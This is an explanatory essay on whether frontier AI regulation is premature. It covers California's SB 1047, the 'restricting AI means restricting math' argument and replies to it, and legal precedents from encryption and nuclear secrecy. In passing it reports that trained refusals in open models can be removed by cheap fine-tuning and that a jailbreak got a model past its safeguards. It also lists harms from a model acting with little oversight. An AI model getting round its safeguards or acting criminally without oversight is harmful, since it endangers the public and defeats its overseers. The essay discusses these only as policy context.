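# Is it too early to regulate frontier AI? The "regulating math" objection and the replies to it

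## Frontier AI rules and the experts who say they come too early

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so the list changes from year to year. Frontier AI regulation consists of laws, in force or proposed, that place duties on the developers of these models. The European Union and California have both passed such laws. A sizeable group of AI researchers, economists, investors and civil libertarians thinks they come too early. Their objection took its present form in 2024, during a fight over SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed.

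### Models, products and agents

A model consists of a fairly short computer program and its weights, a very long list of numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) uses Meta's Llama 3 as an example in *What policy makers need to know about AI*. Its program has fewer than 300 lines, and its weights begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004. To run it, a computer turns text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights over many rounds, and turns the result back into text.

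Training starts from random weights. The model computes a guess at the next word in a stretch of text, and the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The program repeats this a huge number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 FLOP.

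Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that already works, and it costs little. Howard described a Chinese model, Qwen 2, whose answers about Taiwan followed the Communist Party's line. Other developers fine-tuned it for roughly 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version called Taiwan a sovereign state. Fine-tuning can also add or remove trained refusals, one of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported that removing them from the leading open models of the time took under $2.50 and 45 minutes. Other safeguards, such as filters and account checks, run on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply when someone else runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify.

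A model is also different from a product. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that in mid-2024 used the model GPT-4o and a second model to moderate content. Howard uses "release" to mean handing over a model's weights and code, and "deployment" to mean running a system built on them. An agent is a deployed system in which the model's output triggers actions. The surrounding software runs the commands that the model writes, feeds back the results and lets the model continue, often for many rounds without human involvement.

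Lawmakers can regulate particular uses of AI or the models themselves. A use-level rule, such as a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, covers a particular application or act, whatever technology is behind it. A model-level rule binds a model's developer, however people later use the model. Frontier AI laws consist mostly of model-level rules. They target dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons. They usually cover only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, known as a compute threshold.

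The duties themselves, roughly from lightest to heaviest, are these:

- Publishing a safety plan that describes how the developer will find and limit catastrophic risks. In SB 53, which became law in 2025, the California Legislature required large frontier developers to write, follow and publish one.
- Reporting serious incidents to the state, for instance the theft of a model's weights.
- Securing the weights against theft, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls.
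- Testing for dangerous capabilities, usually before release.
- Liability for harm. A negligence rule makes a careless developer pay; strict liability makes the developer pay however careful it was.
- Licensing, under which a developer needs a government's permission to train or deploy a model at all.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and the youth organisation Encode Justice.

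According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the bill's early March version required developers to determine before training whether they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model would have a hazardous capability. They had to certify that finding, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Developers that could not make the finding could still train the model, but with more precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce called the scheme a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which otherwise defended the bill, also found the pre-training assessment confusing, and its June amendments removed the exemption that depended on that assessment.

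Larger concessions followed in August, which Nathan Calvin listed on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. They also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, and allowed fines only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

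The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its final form, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. No known model was that large when Wiener drafted it. The harms it addressed were also very large:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
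- the same scale of loss from a model acting with little oversight, in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. That exclusion is a crude test of marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing technology makes possible.

Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable one of these harms, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The penalty for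 a first violation could reach 10% of the price of the training compute, or about $10 million for a model just over the threshold.

The camps cut across industry and academia. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that sided with the supporters. The developer Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

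OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB-1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that OpenAI argued partly that national security risks belong to the federal government. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, and Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, named the eminent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Meta's Yann LeCun among its critics. Eight members of Congress asked for a veto, Fortune (2024) reported, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. It passed anyway, with a final Senate vote of 29 to 9.

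### Common misreadings of the bill

Much of the public argument was about provisions the bill did not contain, or no longer contained. Critics wrote that developers would have to prove that every possible use of a model was safe. But the text they were attacking required "reasonable assurance", and Brookings pointed out that the bill expressly distinguished this from certainty. The critics' reading fits the March draft somewhat better, because that draft required developers to exclude a possibility, which is a demanding standard.

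Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. But perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. The perjury clause was also gone by the final vote.

The "kill switch" is a harder case. In an August op-ed, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) wrote that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development, because nobody would build on a program that its maker could switch off. The Assembly committee had already said that downloaded models would contain no such switch. But her worry had some basis in the June text, which limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled but set no such limit for "a covered model" itself. The August amendments added that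 limit. The bill still placed a real burden on open-weight releases, though a different one, because a jury might decide that publishing the weights of a dangerous model was itself careless.

Li also feared that the bill would harm "budding coders" and universities. The thresholds excluded nearly all of them, and she acknowledged that academic models were below the thresholds at the time, but she worried that better-funded public research might one day cross them. The bill also did not create a licence. The June version came closest, since it would have required developers, from 2028, to get an accredited auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The final text kept the audits but dropped the certificate.

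Supporters also misread the bill. Wiener told critics in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But the final text allowed fines for violations that caused any bodily harm or property damage, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Anthropic warned that this power could lead to overreach. Calvin thought the risk was small because California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

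### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message gives little support to the view that regulation should wait, though people often cite it for that. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he accepted that California might have to act alone. He objected to the bill's design because it singled out models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

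The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that spring that small models can pose greater risks than large ones, though Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really held this view. The blog's claim that nobody was lobbying for a stricter bill to cover small models was better supported. Newsom then convened an expert working group on frontier models, and Wiener returned the next year with SB 53, a narrower bill focused on transparency.

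### Three claims inside one word

People who call such laws premature do so for different reasons. AI researchers such as Ng, Li, LeCun and Howard base their case on how the technology works and what open models have done for science. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz fear the laws will hurt startups and open-source software. Economists who object weigh lost or delayed innovation against harms that nobody can yet measure well. Civil libertarians worry about state control over what people may write, publish and know.

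Supporters of frontier AI rules include researchers such as Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, who expect severe risks within years. Advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice do not trust companies to keep voluntary promises. Legislators such as Wiener want those promises written into law. Anthropic, a developer that would have to comply, has argued for a flexible version of such rules.

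"Premature" bundles together three separate claims, and most of the critics above make more than one.

One objection is that the law regulates the wrong thing. Ng, writing in TIME in August 2024, compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He would regulate the applications rather than the motor. Howard argues that weights and code do nothing until somebody deploys them, so the law should govern deployed systems and leave release alone. If this is right, a model-level rule is a mistake in any year, even after a disaster, so the objection is not strictly about timing.

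Another objection is that the risk is unproven. Representative Zoe Lofgren, writing as the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), told Wiener that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. The Nation (2024) published a blunt reply that nobody had said the casualties had already happened, and that the bill was meant to prevent them. Both statements are true, which suggests that the disagreement is over what should count as evidence of a harm that has not yet occurred. One candidate is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Test results and incidents can weaken this objection over time, unlike the objection to what the law regulates.

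The last claim is that it is too early to regulate, even if the risk is real and models are the right thing to regulate. Lofgren made this claim too, objecting to "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science" because the bill relied on standards and evaluations that did not yet exist. The claim reflects what is now often called the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the evidence is strong and waiting until it may be too late to act well. Anthropic traced much of the disagreement among experts to this problem. Fast progress makes rules urgent, but it also means that the methods a rule would prescribe are still being researched.

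The force of the timing objection depends on the kind of rule, as Anthropic's response to SB 1047 illustrates. In June 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that it was too early for the regulation the bill proposed. By 21 August he had signed a letter cautiously favouring the bill. The letter attributes the change to amendments that had removed most of the state's power to prescribe methods and left developers to write their own safety plans.

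## The argument that regulating AI means regulating mathematics

Some critics who say that frontier AI laws regulate the wrong thing go as far as to say that the laws regulate mathematics. Their reasoning is that running a model is mostly multiplication. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz made the argument famous. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

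### What Andreessen and Horowitz said

In December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, Andreessen posted that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship were all "the same thing", without mentioning mathematics. Global Nerdy's *Marc Andreessen’s bad AI take* reproduces the post. He added mathematics in 2023, writing that "'Regulation' of AI (math) is the foundation of a new totalitarianism". In March 2024 he posted the version that people usually quote: "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips." The 2023 and 2024 lines both appear in Hays (2024), *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*, a news report on a rebuttal by Dario Amodei.

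Those posts are about what a government would have to control in order to control AI. They do not claim that AI is harmless. Andreessen came close to that claim in a June 2023 essay, where he wrote that AI is a machine and will no more come alive than a toaster will, as Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'* reported. People often confuse the two claims, and some replies to him address one when he was making the other.

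Horowitz gave the fullest version of the argument on 13 February 2026, in an interview with the podcast host Alexander Wissner-Gross, who writes as AWG. In AWG (2026), *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, he recalls telling a Biden White House official that AI is mathematics at its core, so regulating models means "outlawing math in some way". He told the official that the government was either outlawing parts of mathematics or telling people that they "can't do enough math". The second description is a hostile but recognisable account of a compute threshold, although SB 1047 let developers exceed its threshold and only imposed duties on those who did.

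### The White House meeting

According to Horowitz, the official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and added that the government had done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of that work is still secret. Horowitz says he was shocked.

Andreessen had told the story first, in July 2024, on a podcast the two men recorded to explain their endorsement of Donald Trump. Fortune (2024) quoted his version, which he called "verbatim". In it, the official says that the government turned whole areas of physics into state secrets, that the research "vanished", and that the government will do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen said he could not tolerate the possibility of linear algebra becoming a state secret. When he retold the story to the journalist Bari Weiss that December, the official's threat was conditional, with the government doing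 this if it decided it needed to.

Every version of the story includes the precedent from physics, and somebody probably did cite it, because two people remember it and it is a natural reply to a visitor who has just accused the government of outlawing mathematics. The most important difference is that the official only claims a power in Horowitz's version, but also announces an intention to use it in Andreessen's July version. The two witnesses are business partners. One was explaining a political endorsement when he told the story, and the other was speaking almost two years after the event.

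Andreessen also told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials at his meetings in the spring of 2024 had described "full government control" over a few large companies and had advised against even starting new ones, according to Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, quotes him telling Weiss that the government meant to wrap "two or three big companies" in a "government cocoon". TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) described this more cautiously, as what he believed after the meetings.

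Neither man has named the official. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes them as saying on the July podcast that they had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. None of the three appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the exchange, and the speaker may have been someone else. In 2025 Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that it was hard to dictate rules while the technology's path was so uncertain, and that he would rather have flexible tools ready. He defended export controls on advanced chips in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. These views seem at odds with a plan to classify linear algebra, but he expressed them after leaving office.

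Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the closest to an outside witness. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reported that Weiss asked him about Andreessen's account. According to TechCrunch, Altman said he had been in a room with the administration and other companies, but added, "Never anything like that". He had a reason to deny a plan to limit AI to a few companies, since OpenAI would have been one of them. He did not mention secret mathematics. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, reposted Andreessen's account in March 2026 with the word "True", but Sacks did not work for the Biden administration and gave no new evidence.

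Most likely, an official claimed a power in conversation and two investors heard a threat. The administration's public policy was much milder. Its executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on the very largest training runs and did not make any mathematics secret. Even if the official meant everything in Andreessen's version, that would be a reason to distrust that official. Whether a law like SB 1047 restricts mathematics is a separate question that has to be judged on the argument itself.

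### The premises, and three ways to read them

Written out, the argument is short:

1. A model is a mathematical object.
2. To restrict a model is therefore to restrict mathematics.
3. Governments should not restrict mathematics, or cannot.

So governments should not restrict models, or cannot.

People who use the slogan lean on different parts of this, and there are at least three arguments inside it:

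- The identity reading is about what a model is. A model is numbers and operations on numbers, which makes it the wrong kind of thing for a safety law to govern, and perhaps the wrong kind of thing to fear.
- The liberty reading is about rights. People are entitled to learn, publish and calculate, and a government that polices models will end up policing those activities.
- The futility reading is about enforcement. Mathematical knowledge spreads and files copy perfectly, so a restriction will fail, or will bind only the people who obey it.

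The three readings require different kinds of evidence. The identity reading depends on what the words mean, so no incident or test result could confirm or refute it. The liberty reading depends on what a particular law forbids. The futility reading depends on how quickly copies of a model and rivals to it appear, so it could be right about one model and wrong about another.

### Brains, tigers and invoices

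The usual reply to the identity reading, which Amodei gave at a conference in San Francisco in November 2024, is that it proves too much. He said that a neuron fires and sums up calculations, so a brain is mathematics too, and he mocked the conclusion that would follow: "Like, we shouldn't be afraid of Hitler, it's just math." By the same reasoning, the whole universe is mathematics and nobody could regulate anything.

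Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, make the same argument using chemistry. In *Aren’t AIs “just math”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the slogan to calling humans "just biochemistry", and joke about surviving a tiger attack by remembering that the tiger is only atoms. They say the mistake is to assume that a thing must resemble its parts. The 1s and 0s in a computer can encode a photograph of flowers, even though the photograph is not about numbers, and multiplications can likewise add up to a conversation or a chess move.

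They also dispute the first premise. A running AI, they write, is a physical machine whose operations mathematics can describe. That distinction matters for regulation because data centres use electricity and send emails, which an abstract function does not do.

The reply is only partly fair to Andreessen. Amodei's remark about Hitler rebuts the view that AI cannot be dangerous because it is mathematics. It fits the toaster passage better than the March 2024 post, which was about what a government would end up restricting. A person could fear a totalitarian state and still think that AI was extremely dangerous.

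A model also differs from a brain in that its weights are themselves numbers, while mathematics only roughly describes a brain. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly, and two computers given the same weights and input will carry out the same calculation, apart from small rounding differences. So a defender of the slogan can say that a model is mathematical in a stricter sense than a tiger is, and that Amodei's reply conflates the two senses.

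But digital examples can repair the reply. A computer virus and a stolen database of medical records are both strings of numbers in the strict sense, and a false invoice consists partly of arithmetic. Laws against spreading viruses, selling medical records and faking invoices all limit what people may do with certain numbers, and hardly anyone thinks these laws outlaw mathematics. The first premise is therefore true of models in a sense, but in that sense it is also true of nearly everything on a computer, so a legislator cannot use it to decide which of those things to leave alone.

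### What the objectors can say instead

The best answer from proponents of the objection is that their case never depended on regulating AI being literally the same as regulating mathematics. Horowitz appealed to liberty when he told Wissner-Gross that restricting knowledge is "a very dangerous idea in general". He also argued that such restrictions are futile, since secrecy had not worked even for the atomic bomb, whose design the Soviet Union obtained down to the trigger mechanism.

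The liberty version of the objection is strongest against strict controls on open-weight models. To enforce a ban on a file that anyone can copy, a government would have to stop people from publishing it, and might eventually want to know what they were running on their own computers. The computer scientist Julian Togelius has raised this concern about personal computing. It is a serious concern whether or not a model is just mathematics.

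The phrase "restricting math" obscures how much AI rules differ in their effect on liberty. A duty to publish a safety plan, such as the one in SB 53, forbids no calculations. A duty to guard model weights against theft restricts thieves. A licensing requirement for training does forbid some calculations, but only for the handful of companies that can afford them. Criminal penalties for possessing weights would reach private individuals. The liberty reading is a strong objection to criminal penalties, a debatable one to licensing, and a weak one to the duties that legislatures have mostly passed.

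Events in 2026 tested the futility reading. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Sixteen days later the Chinese developer Zhipu reported that its latest model came close to Mythos at finding security bugs. In *YOU CANNOT BAN MATH, SOFTWARE, OR PHYSICS*, the Substack writer guillermopower (2026) took this as proof that such bans remove a capability only "from the defenders who obey the law". More than 100 cybersecurity executives had signed a letter making a similar point about defenders.

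That episode is good evidence that one government cannot keep a capability to itself for long by restricting one company, but weaker evidence that containment is impossible. Besides published mathematics, Zhipu needed chips, data and engineers to train its model, and governments can restrict access to some of these. Sullivan told The Verge that the head of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had repeatedly named chips as his company's main constraint. Horowitz's bomb example has the same weakness, because the Soviet Union still needed plutonium after it stole the design. Andreessen himself listed "math, software, and chips", which are not equally hard to control.

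A rule that delays a dangerous capability by a year can also be useful, because it gives defenders time to fix their software, if they use it. Whether that benefit outweighs the rule's drawbacks is an empirical question that has to be answered separately for each capability.

The liberty and futility readings are compatible if a rule mainly binds honest people, even though restrictions that always fail seem hardly worth fearing as tyranny. Horowitz draws on both readings when he says that secrecy failed to stop the Soviet Union and wonders whether it has held back physics ever since. If spies and foreign laboratories ignore a rule while domestic researchers give up, the country loses their research and gets little safety in return. This combined version is the strongest form of the objection. It is also an ordinary argument about costs and benefits, like those people make about gun or drug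 laws, and calling AI "mathematics" adds nothing to it.

Horowitz does not seem to hold the absolute version. Techdirt quotes him on the July 2024 podcast comparing early AI rules to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that does 500 miles an hour. He said regulation should come once things start happening that need it. But if regulating models meant outlawing mathematics, it would be just as wrong after those things had happened. The car comparison is an argument about timing, and it depends on AI being something a government may regulate.

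### One rule applied to five objects

The slogan is easier to judge against a specific rule. Suppose a law requires anyone supplying an item to the public to check first whether it would substantially help an unskilled person break into the computers that run a power grid, and to withhold it if it would. This rule is similar to, but simpler than, the pre-release duty in SB 1047. The five items below all relate to the same model.

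No frontier AI law covers anything like a textbook on matrix multiplication, the operation that models perform most. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them means repeatedly combining a row of one with a column of the other. The row (2, 3) and the column (4, 5), for example, give 2 × 4 + 3 × 5, which is 23. A law that made the publisher check such a textbook for danger would regulate mathematics in the fullest sense, and everything Andreessen said about linear algebra would apply. It would also be absurd, because the same operation is used in computer graphics and bridge design, and the book brings nobody noticeably closer to attacking a power grid.

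A paper describing an architecture is a closer case. An architecture is the plan of a model, specifying which operations it performs and in what order. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper from Google, introduced the most influential one, the transformer. The paper's contents can fairly be called mathematics, although they are also an engineering recipe. A law that held the paper back would suppress an idea, so the liberty reading would apply with nearly full force. The check would also have found nothing, because the models in the paper translated English into German and French, and the plan alone does not reveal what a far larger model will be able to do after training on far more text.

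The description of AI as mathematics starts to fail with the file of weights. The file contains numbers, but nobody could derive them from axioms, and a second training run from a different random start would produce different ones. If someone randomly shuffled the weights of a model that can break into power grids, the new file would contain the same numbers, and a computer could put it through the same sequence of multiplications. But the model would produce gibberish, and the law would not apply to it. A law aimed at mathematics would treat both files alike, but whether this law applies depends on what a file does when someone runs it.

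At this step, "mathematics" no longer describes what the law regulates. The file is still mathematics, as a photograph or a virus is, but that doesn't explain why the rule exists. The other readings of the objection still apply. Posting weights online is publication, and courts have had to decide how far the law protects the publication of code. The futility argument is also strongest here, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But if nothing works after release, any useful check has to come before it.

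A paid online service is even further from mathematics. Customers receive answers, not the weights, and the developer decides who may have an account and which requests to refuse. The June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted this kind of service. The government acted on a claimed jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from the rest in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide, leaving the weights unchanged on its servers.

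Someone can think the order was bad without believing that it banned mathematics. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that were already known, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing anything. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". Sacks had warned on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast that approval systems come to reward whoever has the best government affairs team, according to StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), yet he defended the order as a reluctant one. These objections are to arbitrary power and poor drafting, and would apply equally to a government that pulled a drug or an aircraft from the market without saying what would make it acceptable.

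Later dealings between officials and OpenAI also concerned a product. Altman said in July that the company had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before a release, but he did not specify them, as Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. In September he called the government's voluntary review of the forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Andreessen, meanwhile, had joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes. Techdirt could find no public protest from him or Horowitz about that summer's restrictions. The apparent lack of protest may reflect their politics, but it has no bearing on whether their argument is sound.

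The last object is an agent that has been given passwords by its developer or user, for example to an electricity company's network. A rule for such an agent governs break-ins. Calling the agent's conduct mathematics is like calling a burglar's conduct electrochemistry, so Amodei's comparison with brains is about right here, though it was too hasty for a file of weights. Amodei had agents in mind himself. He told the same conference that the models of 2024 were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk, and that developers would have to control agents better than they controlled chatbots. The liberty reading protects little here, since nobody has a right to use calculation to break into someone else's network. Even Howard would have the law govern a system like this one.

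## Whether governments may restrict code, model weights and knowledge

The fear that governments will outlaw mathematics is older than today's AI industry. In the 1990s the US government required licences to export encryption software, which is mathematics in much the same sense as a model is. People who wrote such software sued the government. Decades earlier, Congress had passed a law making part of nuclear physics secret. Both episodes are evidence about whether restricting models would violate a liberty and whether it would work.

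### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department controlled strong encryption software as a munition, because it wanted American intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign messages. Posting the software on the internet counted as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper with equations, in source code (the text of a program as a programmer writes it) and later in plain English instructions. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the State Department told him that he needed a licence to export any of the three. The department gave up its claim to the paper in June 1995, after he had sued. Andreessen's worry about linear algebra is less far-fetched than it sounds, because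 officials did for a time claim the power to license the export of a paper of equations.

The Commerce Department took over the encryption export rules at the end of 1996. They required a licence to export encryption code on a floppy disk, but not to export the same code in a printed book. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could not challenge the final decision in court.

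### What the courts held

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit held, 2–1, that the encryption rules were an unlawful prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, and that requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would certainly face the same scrutiny. The government had argued that code is different because it can control a machine directly, but Fletcher replied that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a function.

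No American court has given the liberty reading better support, but the ruling was narrow. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the 1s and 0s that a machine runs. Much of its objection was to unlimited official discretion and missing deadlines, which better drafting could fix. It also noted that a government may block a publication that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation, an argument the government had not made. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought that encryption code was mainly a tool and that most people who wanted it had no interest in reading it. The opinion also no longer has legal force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew it to rehear the case, then sent the case back to the trial judge in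 April 2000 after the government had loosened the rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said that courts should consider the code's function when deciding whether a regulation is justified. National security can outweigh free speech, but the government has to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would actually reduce them. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met this standard, because the government had just changed them.

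*Universal v. Corley* (2001) went further in the government's favour. Eric Corley ran a hacker magazine whose website had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was partly speech but upheld an order to take it down. It compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan engraved on it, which a government may ban because it opens locks, whatever the slogan says. When Corley's side compared code to a blueprint or a recipe, the judges answered that a person has to read and understand a recipe before anything happens, while code can take effect after a single click.

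The appeal judges in *Corley* also treated easy copying as a reason to act early. Anyone who received DeCSS could send perfect copies around the world at once. The trial judge therefore thought it rational to assume that people would use the program as soon as it was released, and the appeal judges quoted him with approval. Critics of AI rules usually cite easy copying to show that restrictions are pointless, but the judges used it to justify stopping distribution at the source.

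But the order didn't get rid of DeCSS. People printed it on T-shirts, and in 2001 the programmer Phil Carmody found a prime number whose binary form is a compressed copy of the source code of a program that does the same job. A restriction can be lawful and still fail, so a government that answers the objection about liberty still has to show that its restriction would work.

### Why the encryption controls ended

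In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most retail encryption products, and allowed anyone to post source code publicly after notifying the government. The lawsuits were one of several pressures for the change. Foreign firms were selling strong encryption that American firms could not export, online shopping needed it, and PGP, an encryption program by the American programmer Phil Zimmermann, had been circulating worldwide since 1991. No court had given a final judgment against the rules by then, which suggests that commerce and foreign competition mattered at least as much as the constitutional challenges.

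The controls also did damage that outlasted them. To get licences, American companies had built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into the versions of their products they sold abroad. Some web software still supported it in 2015, when researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that forced browsers and websites to use it. The rule was still making people less secure fifteen years after the government had dropped it, which makes it a very good example for the argument that early technical rules can do lasting harm.

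How far the encryption example applies to AI depends on what the rule restricts. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and a competent programmer could have rewritten it from the paper. Recreating a frontier model from a paper also takes chips, data and a great deal of money, so few organisations can do it. The harms differ too, since encryption mostly protects its users and hurt the government mainly by making surveillance harder, while a model that is good at finding security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore strong evidence against restricting published files and widely understood methods, but much weaker evidence against restricting a model that one company keeps on its own servers.

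### Secret from birth

The White House official in Horowitz's story cited nuclear physics, and that precedent is real. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954, "restricted data" includes all data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is "born secret", meaning that an idea is restricted as soon as somebody has it, even a private citizen working from library books. The Act did not make all of physics secret. Particle physics, for example, stayed open, and the government released a great deal of reactor research in the 1950s.

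The doctrine has had one serious test in court. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren, in Wisconsin, barred publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anybody build one at home. He reasoned that barring the article by mistake would seriously infringe free speech, but allowing it by mistake could contribute to nuclear war. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

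No appeal court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional, so both sides can use the case. Supporters of restrictions can cite it as a precedent for suppressing technical knowledge to prevent a feared catastrophe, while opponents can cite it to show how hard such suppression is to maintain once several people can work out the secret independently.

Horowitz claims that secrecy failed even for the atomic bomb, and he is mostly right about the knowledge of how to design one. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a close copy. Many historians think that Fuchs and the other spies saved the Soviet programme a year or two, so secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by roughly that long if it had held. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with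 no weapons experience to design a bomb from public literature, and they had a credible design within three years. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, largely because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make and fairly easy to monitor.

Model weights are hard to place in this history because they resemble both plutonium and Morland's article. Like plutonium, they take rare equipment and a large budget to produce. Once they exist, anyone with a copy can make more for almost nothing, as with the article. But a reader of the article still needed a bomb factory to build a weapon, while someone with the weights needs only enough computers to run them.

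### Are weights speech?

The encryption cases concerned source code, and lawyers disagree about whether their reasoning extends to model weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that it does not. Programmers write source code partly to explain things to each other, he says, but nobody reads weights. He compares a short program that anyone with a little Python can follow with the weights of a toy model, which even a skilled engineer can't interpret.

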